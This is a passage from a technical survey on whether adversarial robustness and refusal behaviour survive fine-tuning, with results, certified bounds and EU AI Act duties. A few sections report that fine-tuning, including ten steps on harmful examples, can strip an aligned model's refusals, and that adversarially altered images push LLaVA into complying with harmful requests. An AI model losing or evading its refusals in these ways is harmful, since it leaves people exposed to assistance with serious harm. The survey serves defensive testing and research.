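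$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s_y(g_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),g_{\theta_0}(x_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s_y(g_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),g_{\theta_0}(x_j))},$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the attacked version of text $x_i$ and $s_y$ is a learned similarity score for label $y$.

Suppose the batch holds 32 positive film reviews. The score is used to pick out, from the new model's features for an attacked review, which of the 32 sets of pretrained features belongs to the same review. A model that gave every positive review identical features could classify them all correctly, but it would do no better than chance on this matching task. The batch is restricted to one label because training the model to push reviews with different labels apart in this task would interfere with classification. When the team dropped this restriction, accuracy under attack fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

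They attacked 1,000 test examples from each dataset in two ways. The Genetic attack evolves a population of altered texts, and PWWS replaces the most influential words first. Each cell gives accuracy under Genetic, then under PWWS.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews (IMDB) | 38.1% / 40.7% | 74.8% / 68.3% | 77.2% / 70.1% |
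| RoBERTa, film reviews (IMDB) | 42.1% / 45.6% | 70.3% / 63.3% | 73.5% / 66.3% |
| BERT, SNLI | 40.1% / 19.4% | 75.7% / 72.9% | 77.5% / 74.3% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 43.4% / 20.4% | 82.6% / 79.9% | 83.5% / 81.1% |

Adversarial training produced most of the robustness, and RIFT added between 0.9 and 3.2 points. RIFT also raised BERT's clean accuracy by 0.2 points on film reviews and 1.0 on SNLI. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights was less reliable. It lowered BERT's accuracy under the Genetic attack on film reviews from 74.8% to 73.9%, though it helped slightly against PWWS. These results support Dong and colleagues' view that preserving information in the features is better than preserving the weights. They don't show that adversarial robustness survives fine-tuning, because the pretrained BERT and RoBERTa were never robust to these attacks.

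Another method limits which weights fine-tuning updates. *ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) runs each text through the model twice, randomly switching off different units each time. It holds back updates to weights that strongly affect the difference between the two outputs, and to weights whose gradients have suddenly changed in size. On four tasks from AdvGLUE, a collection of texts altered by 14 kinds of attack, this raised RoBERTa-base's average accuracy from 24.8% to 41.1%. Accuracy on the unaltered versions of the tasks fell by 0.3 points. The altered texts are fixed in advance, so an attack aimed at the fine-tuned model could lower accuracy further.

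### Published models and their descendants

The experiments so far compare training methods under controlled conditions. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied models in practical use on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They collected 45,688 text classifiers and traced which had come from which. They then chose ten pairs, each a published model and a version that someone had fine-tuned from it, and attacked both models with six methods, using texts from four collections of reviews.

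The attacks succeeded more often against the fine-tuned model in eight of the ten pairs, by an average of 16.84 percentage points. All eight used architectures that the paper groups under BERT. In the other two pairs, which used the Electra architecture, the fine-tuned model was harder to attack. The paper's summary gives an average rise of 12.60 points, which may cover all ten pairs.

Several features of the study make these numbers hard to interpret. It counts an attack as successful whenever the model misclassifies the altered text, so a model that already misclassified the original would look vulnerable. Many of the fine-tuned models were also trained for tasks unrelated to English reviews. The two largest rises, of more than 30 and 35 points, came from a hate-speech detector adapted to detect harassment in Spanish and a financial sentiment model adapted to recognise environmental and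 social topics. Part of each rise could come from using the model outside its task. Three of the eight BERT pairs also share an original model, and two pairs are too few to show that Electra itself protects robustness.

Qin and colleagues also checked whether texts that exposed a weakness in the original model also exposed one in its descendant. They report that 78.57% did in their results section, but give 71.3% in the introduction. Some overlap would occur by chance, because attacks succeeded 52.70% of the time on average across the models they tested. Still, the figures suggest that an attacker could use a public model to find promising targets in private models built from it, much as Zhang, Sang and colleagues found for ImageNet backbones.

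### Refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported this after fine-tuning Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Current models and fine-tuning services may behave differently, so developers need to test the model they use.

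The cause is similar to that of the loss of robustness in image classifiers. A dataset of harmless requests doesn't reward the model for refusing harmful ones, so training on it doesn't protect refusals. Almost every example also teaches the model to do what the user asks, and the model may generalise this to requests it used to refuse.

Developers can include examples of appropriate refusals in the fine-tuning data, along with harmless requests that only sound dangerous, so that the model doesn't start refusing too much. They can limit how far training moves the model from its original behaviour. Many also run the same refusal tests before and after fine-tuning, and use separate filters on requests and answers, which work even if the chat model's weights change. None of these measures guarantees that the model will refuse every harmful request.

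Success means something different for refusal than for robustness within a norm budget. A robust classifier gives the same correct answer to every input within a fixed distance of the original. Harmful requests can't be defined by such a distance, because two requests can mean the same thing in entirely different words, and changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous. A model that complied with everything or refused everything would be perfectly stable, so testers have to measure both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. A loss of refusal can also show up on plain requests without an attack, whereas a loss of adversarial robustness may be invisible until someone attacks the model.

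In tests on LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues found that a model can have one of the two properties without the other. They gave the model 40 harmful requests, each with an image altered to encourage compliance, and counted how many it complied with.

| Image encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
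| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

Against attacks of up to 32/255, the robust encoders kept compliance close to its no-attack level. They did not lower that level, and LLaVA still complied with about a third of the requests when the image was unaltered. The team warns that stronger attacks may reduce the protection. Even a perfectly robust encoder could only stop small image changes from affecting the answer, and refusal would still depend on the language model.

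## What a guarantee made before adaptation still covers

So far, researchers have mostly checked whether robustness survived by testing the adapted model. The laboratory that releases a backbone could settle part of the question in advance by proving a property of it once, and developers could rely on that proof later. How far they can rely on it depends on whether adaptation changes the head, the backbone's weights, or only the examples in a prompt.

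### A new head on a frozen backbone

The margin condition of Nern and colleagues needs an upper limit on how far an attack can shift the features, and their own estimates came from attacks, which give only a lower limit. Some networks come with a proven upper limit. Suppose a backbone satisfies

$$\|g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_\theta(x)\|_2 \le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every input $x$ and every change $\delta$. Combining this with the margin condition, the prediction $y$ cannot change as long as

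$$\|\delta\|_2 \;<\; \frac{1}{K}\,\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f(x)_y-f(x)_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

The laboratory supplies $K$, and the developer computes the rest from the new head and one pass through the network. If $K=1$ and an image has a normalized margin of 0.9, its certified radius is 0.9. For a CIFAR-sized image with pixel values between 0 and 1, that radius allows every value to change by about 4/255. The argument doesn't depend on the pretraining images or classes, so it holds for any new task.

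A radius of 0.9 is large for a real network. When $K=1$, the features of two images are no farther apart than the images themselves, which limits the margins any head can achieve. LipNeXt certified fewer than half of ImageNet images at a radius less than a sixth of 0.9.

The developer gets a larger radius by using the actual rows of the head than by treating the head and backbone as one network with a single Lipschitz constant. The head's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any input, and the distance between two rows is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that norm, often less. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.8, the two rows are 2 apart and the head's spectral norm is 1.6. The formula for the whole network gives a radius of $1.8/(1.6\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.80$, while using the rows gives $1.8/2 = 0.9$.

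The backbone also has to be exactly the function in the proof. Batch-normalisation layers can change it without the developer noticing, because in training mode they keep updating their stored averages even when all the weights are frozen. Many programs also divide each colour channel by its standard deviation before the image reaches the backbone. If that deviation is 0.25 and the laboratory's proof starts after this step, the division makes every change to the image four times as large, so a certified radius of 0.9 in the proof is only 0.225 for the original image.

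Many verification methods prove only a local bound, which holds around particular inputs. Nern and colleagues note that computing a network's exact local Lipschitz constant is intractable in general, so verifiers compute looser bounds. Suppose a verifier has proved, for each of 10,000 photographs, that no change of length up to 0.5 moves the features by more than 0.3. This bound doesn't depend on labels, so if a developer relabels the same photographs and trains a new head, every photograph with a margin above 0.3 is certified at a radius of 0.5.

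The local bound doesn't cover photographs outside the verified set, so the developer has to run the verifier again on each new one. But if the verifier succeeded on 95% of 10,000 photographs drawn at random from one source, then with 95% confidence it would succeed on at least 93.8% of all photographs from that source. Images for a new task usually come from a different source, where the backbone may be far less stable.

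### Fine-tuning with no limit on the weights

Once fine-tuning changes the backbone, the bound $K$ may no longer hold. Suppose the backbone has 20 layers, each with a weight matrix of spectral norm 1 followed by an activation function that never increases distances, so $K=1$. If fine-tuning adds to each matrix a change with a spectral norm of at most 0.1, each layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.1, and the whole backbone by up to $1.1^{20}\approx 6.7$. For an image that still has a margin of 0.9, the provable radius falls from 0.9 to about 0.13.

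| Largest change per layer | Limit on the Lipschitz constant | Provable radius at a margin of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 6.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 38.3 | 0.02 |

These are worst-case bounds, not measured losses. To reach the limit of 6.7, each layer's change would have to stretch the direction that the previous layer had stretched most. Fine-tuning may fall far short of that, and the model may be as robust as before. The smaller radius means only that the old proof no longer rules out attacks beyond it. Measuring the new norms can give a larger radius, since a layer whose norm could have reached 1.1 may have stayed at 1.02.

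The table also assumes that the margin is still 0.9, which the old proof doesn't establish. If the layers have no constant terms and the activations map zero to zero, fine-tuning can move the features of an unaltered image by up to $1.1^{20}-1\approx 5.7$ times the image's length. A CIFAR image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so the possible movement is far larger than the margin. To guarantee before fine-tuning that a prediction with a margin of 0.9 would stay the same under the old head, the developer would have to keep each layer's change below about 0.0016. It is much easier to measure the new margin after fine-tuning, which takes a single pass through the network.

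The number of weights a method trains is a poor guide to the size of the change. LoRA's corrections have low rank, but even a rank-one correction can have any spectral norm, and one with a norm of 0.1 weakens the bound as much as a full-rank correction with the same norm. LoRA's advantage is that the developer can calculate the norm of a low-rank correction with little compute and limit it during training.

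In a network of the kind just described, bias-only tuning leaves $K$ unchanged, because the constant terms don't affect how far apart two inputs end up. Only the margins need recomputing. Hua and colleagues found that bias-only tuning on clean images left a robust Swin transformer with less than 1% robust accuracy, but that transformer had no proven global bound. Its features were stable around the images it had learned to handle, and new constant terms could shift its internal signals to where they were less stable.

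### Keeping the weights inside a certified region

Instead of asking what survives an arbitrary update, a developer can work out beforehand which updates are safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call a safe set of weights a locally invariant domain. It is a connected region around the current weights in which every possible model meets a stated requirement on the old task. If $\phi$ measures how badly a model does on an example, the largest such region $T$ solves

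$$\max_T |T| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\phi(\theta',x,y)\right]\le\delta \;\text{ for every } \theta'\in T.$$

Here $|T|$ is the region's size and $\delta$ is the worst average score the developer will accept. In the experiments, $\phi$ was based on accuracy, so the requirement was a minimum accuracy on the old task.

For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs by the weights 2 and −1 and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. The correct answer is "yes" for both of its old examples, (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.4), which give sums of 1 and 0.6. If each weight may move by up to $r$, the sums can fall to $1-2r$ and $0.6-0.9r$, so both answers stay correct while $r$ is below 0.5. If the developer requires only one correct answer out of two, $r$ can rise to about 0.67, which leaves more room for learning.

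Finding the best region of any shape is intractable for a real network, so the team uses boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. The procedure is:

1. Train the model on the old task.
2. Start with a box around the trained weights and use interval bound propagation to find the lowest accuracy that any model in the box could have on the old data. The intervals now describe uncertainty in the weights, whereas in the certificates described earlier they described changes to the input.
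3. Enlarge the box by gradient ascent, with a penalty that grows when the bound violates the requirement. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so this step uses the average probability of the correct class instead.
4. Stop, and check the finished box using true accuracy.
5. Train on the new task with any method. After each update, move every weight that has left its interval back to the nearest limit.

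The guarantee holds for any new data, even data chosen to do harm, because the last step keeps the weights in the box. For a sequence of tasks, the developer computes a box for each task and keeps the weights where the boxes overlap. Anyone who receives the final model can check that it is in the box by comparing each weight with its two limits.

Since the old data are only a sample, the proven accuracy also needs a correction for sampling error. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 1.2 percentage points. The examples must be held out from training, or the estimate will be too high. The paper's text calls for this, but its pseudocode computes the box from the model's training data.

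Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method at three scales:

- On MNIST, they split the ten digits into five pairs and taught them in sequence to a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. Every weight could change within the box.
- On CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-18 and, after the first task, updated only the classifier on top of it.
- On text, they trained linear heads on frozen features from commercial and open language models. A head that had learned to detect hate speech in one dataset then learned from five others. Other heads moved from English reviews to further languages.

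Accuracy was generally competitive with that of methods that reduce forgetting without a guarantee, and the proven minimum was high enough to be useful in many of the tests. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the proven minimum was below the other methods' measured accuracy, as one might expect of a worst-case figure. Learning two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet, an earlier method that shrinks a large box until it is safe.

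The box can make the new task hard to learn. When the MNIST network had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far, accuracy on the second task was 20% with a basic box. The team then used a few examples from the second task to find the weights that mattered most for it. They froze the other 82.5% and allowed the important ones wider intervals, which raised accuracy to 73%, though results varied widely between runs. Without examples from the future task, the best average accuracy was 39%. The largest box was not the most useful, because the optimisation tended to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output.

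The method is hard to apply to a whole foundation model mainly because interval bounds loosen with depth. Even a small interval in an early layer can make the output bound too loose to be useful, so in a deep network the safe intervals for early layers may be so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen. This is why the larger experiments changed only the classifier.

The guarantee also covers only the property that the developer specified. In these experiments that was average accuracy on clean data from the old task, so a model could stay in the box and still lose all its adversarial robustness. The same approach could in principle protect robustness if the intervals described changes to both the weights and the input. In the two-weight example, if an attacker may also change each input by up to 0.1, both answers are safe only while $r$ is below 0.33, compared with 0.5 before. The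 proof would still cover only attacks on the old task's data, so the developer would have to test the new task separately.

### Adding noise to a language model's weights

Randomized smoothing offers another way to get a guarantee for a region of weights, and it works at any model size. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and consider the model's average benchmark score over that noise. If $p(\theta)$ is this average, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for any fine-tuning that moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$,

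$$p(\theta)\;\ge\;\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p(\theta_0))-\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is the usual smoothing theorem, applied to the weights instead of the image. It holds however sensitive the network is, and for any benchmark with a bounded score.

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse. With σ = 0.003, the noisy model's average score was at least 90%. By the formula, the guaranteed score is 78% if fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.0015, 61% at 0.003, and 24% at 0.006.

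These distances are tiny compared with the noise, which moves the 7 billion weights a total distance of about 250, more than 80,000 times as far as 0.003. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so a distance of 0.003 lets about 600 weights move one step each. Ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights out of the useful part of this region almost at once. Chen and colleagues themselves call the guarantee loose.

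The gap between 250 and 0.003 reflects a real difference between random and deliberate changes. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions left the AdvBench score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01, but a small step in the worst direction destroyed every ability measured. Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Moving towards the developer's later version of Qwen had much the same effect as moving in a random direction. With fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, scores fell after a smaller change, and ten steps on harmful examples removed refusals while leaving other abilities intact. The formula has to hold for the worst direction, so it is far too pessimistic for most harmless fine-tuning.

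The guarantee also applies only to the noisy model, so fine-tuned weights deployed without added noise have no guarantee. The allowed distance grows in proportion to σ, so a larger σ would help, but only if the model still works under that much noise. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model (127 million weights) with noise on its weights and found that it lost less of its earlier ability in later fine-tuning. They measured this benefit in experiments, and the proven distance remains small.

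Neither boxes nor smoothing yet gives developers a practical way to fine-tune a whole large model with a guarantee. Boxes have worked where only a few layers change, while smoothing covers every layer of a large model but only if the weights change very little.

### A check that works for only one kind of adaptation

Some methods use a check that takes less computation and is meant to predict whether adaptation will do harm. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026), in *Adapting Without Gradients*, studied one for test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model adjusts to new images without labels. They call it a certificate, but it is an empirical warning sign and does not prove that adaptation is safe. It concerns accuracy on corrupted or unfamiliar images, with no attacker involved.

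The method, CASTER, leaves the network frozen. It stores the average and spread of each class's features in the training data. For each batch of new images, it estimates how the features as a whole have moved and stretched, applies the same transformation to the stored class statistics, and classifies the images against the result. The check then reverses the transformation and measures, for each class, how far the confidently classified images are on average from where the class should be. It divides the largest of these distances by the smallest distance between two classes. If the ratio is above 0.8, or if too few images are available, CASTER keeps the original model's predictions.

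The check caught the worst failures. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a batch of 64 images gives almost no information about most of them. On corrupted ImageNet images, adapting every time lowered accuracy by 21.2 points, a loss the check prevented by rejecting every batch. Across 307 combinations of model and test condition, the ratio was above 3.9 whenever accuracy fell by more than ten points. Adapting every time lowered accuracy by 3.35 points on average, while adapting only when the check passed raised it by 1.69.

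Khazem and Mohamed Serouis applied the same check to Tent, which adapts a model by updating weights in its normalisation layers. The check accepted only 4.3% of Tent's updates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and kept 0.6% of the available gain. It also tended to accept a smaller share of updates in conditions where Tent would have helped more. The check failed because it measures features from the frozen network, and those features can't show whether an update that changes them will help.

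The adversarial sensitivity score has the same limit, since it is useful evidence only while the backbone stays frozen.

### Adapting from examples in the prompt

Transformers can also adapt through in-context learning, which doesn't change their weights. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model infers the task from them. A guarantee about the weights still holds, but the rule the model applies to a new input depends on the examples. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that in a simplified setting, robustness from pretraining can carry over to new tasks learned this way.

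Each task in this setting has two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An input with $d$ numbers is

$$x = y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma).$$

All tasks share the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, but each has its own rotation $U$. The model is a linear transformer, meaning that its attention layers omit the softmax that ordinary transformers use, and it is adversarially pretrained on $T$ such tasks. In each task, it receives $N$ clean labelled examples and then classifies a new input that an attacker has perturbed by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ in ℓ2 norm.

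The yardstick is the robust Bayes error, the lowest error under attack that any classifier could achieve, even one designed with full knowledge of the task. Kumano proves that the pretrained transformer's error on a new task exceeds this minimum by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N},$$

up to a constant factor and with high probability. With enough pretraining tasks and enough clean examples, the transformer becomes as robust as possible on tasks it has never seen, without any further adversarial training.

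This works because the best robust classifier for a task has a simple form. It multiplies the inputs by the weights

$$U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ is zero when there is no attack and grows with the attack budget. The examples in the prompt reveal $U$. The right value of $\tau$ depends only on $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and the budget, which all tasks share, so the transformer can learn it once in pretraining. An attacker with a larger budget would call for a different $\tau$, so the guarantee of the best possible result is for the budget used in pretraining.

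Ordinary pretraining fails because it teaches the transformer to use $\tau=0$. Suppose there are two features and no rotation. The first has mean 2 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01. The best weights for clean data are $2/1=2$ and $0.3/0.01=30$, so the classifier relies mainly on the second feature, which is small but very consistent. It classifies 99.98% of clean inputs correctly, but an attacker who can change the input by a length of 0.73 can reverse that feature and reduce accuracy to 0.7%.

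For this budget, the right value of $\tau$ is 0.5. The weights become $2/1.5=1.33$ and $0.3/0.51=0.59$, so the classifier relies mainly on the large feature. It classifies 98.3% of inputs correctly when they are clean and 90.9% under attack. A transformer with ordinary pretraining would keep inferring the fragile weights for each new task, however many tasks and examples it saw. Kumano proves that the resulting gap never closes, except when all the features that matter have the same variance, because the clean and robust weights then point in the same direction.

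The proof that pretraining reaches this optimum requires the transformer to have at least $r$ layers, where $r$ is the number of different variances among the features that carry information about the class. More layers let the transformer combine more powers of $\Sigma$, and it generally needs $r$ of them to represent the robust weights exactly. In a simulation with $r=10$, ten layers came very close to the minimum error, but two layers were nearly as good.

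In this setting, a robust model can also have lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. Getting within a fixed distance of the best possible error takes a number of examples that grows with $\sqrt{d}$ for robust prediction, while ordinary prediction needs only one.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on tasks that involved telling two classes of photograph apart. The test classes had not appeared in pretraining.

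| Dataset | Ordinary pretraining: clean / under attack | Adversarial pretraining: clean / under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4% / 27.6% | 67.0% / 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0% / 23.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

The large gains under attack suggest that the effect doesn't depend entirely on the simplified model. But 52.8% is a weak result, because always giving the same answer would score 50% on two equally common classes. Models with ordinary pretraining do worse than random guessing under attack.

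This setting is far from that of a deployed language model, where tasks do not share one mean and covariance, inputs are not Gaussian, and a user can't bound an attack on text by its ℓ2 length. The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible weights, but Kumano shows that gradient-based training does so only for a two-layer network in which it trains a single matrix. The theorem limits the average error on a task but does not certify the answer to any particular prompt. It also assumes that the attacker can alter only the new input. Kumano cites work showing that someone who can alter the examples can make a transformer give any output they choose. Systems that fill prompts with retrieved documents or users' text may expose their examples in this way. Kumano says the practical value of such pretraining is unknown at the scale of modern foundation models.

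### What to test again

A developer who adapts a model can use the kind of change to decide which tests to repeat.

| What changed | What to do again |
|---|---|
| Only the head, on a backbone with a proven global bound | Compute the margin of each input. Check that the backbone and preprocessing match the proof. |
| Only the head, on a backbone tested only by attack | Attack the complete classifier on images from the new task. |
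| Weights in the backbone | Measure clean accuracy, attack the final weights, and recompute any certificates. |
| Weights, but within a certified region | Check that every weight is in the region. Run all the tests for the new task. |
| Examples in a prompt | Attack the system with the prompts it will really use, including their examples if an outsider can influence them. |

The developer should run these tests after the last change to the model, including compression for deployment, and attack the finished model rather than the public backbone.

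### Who has to test under European rules

The developer who made the last change is in the best position to run these tests, but may have no legal duty to do so. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

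Many of the models in this field probably fall outside these rules. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A ResNet that classifies photographs generates none of these, and neither does a CLIP encoder on its own. A large model that answers questions about pictures may well qualify.

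For models that do qualify, the European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, and it presumes that a model is that capable if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Under the guidelines, a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation indicates a significant change. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

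Typical fine-tuning uses far less computation than either limit. By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about $4\times10^{17}$ operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the lower limit. Accordingly, the European Commission expects in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider. The FAQ presents the one-third rule as the deciding test, but under the guidelines the rule is indicative and each case needs its own assessment.

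The amount of computation used to modify a model is a reasonable sign of how much its general abilities have changed, but a poor guide to its robustness. Someone could void a guarantee by fine-tuning the model briefly on clean data, using a tiny fraction of the computation that would trigger these duties. Separate rules for AI systems may still apply to a company that builds the modified model into a product.

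In most cases, a modifier who does cross the threshold only has to document the modification, summarize the new training data, and have a copyright policy for those data. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The modifier then has to notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and misuse. According to the European Commission, the evaluation includes adversarial testing. Adversarial testing here means looking for ways the model could cause serious harm, and an attack within a norm budget would be only one possible part of it.

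Different rules apply when the original provider makes the change. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model's life. The provider must therefore keep its documentation up to date, unless an exemption for open-source models applies. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk. When customers fine-tune a model through a provider's online service, it may be unclear who counts as having modified it. The Commission's guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor.

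These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August.
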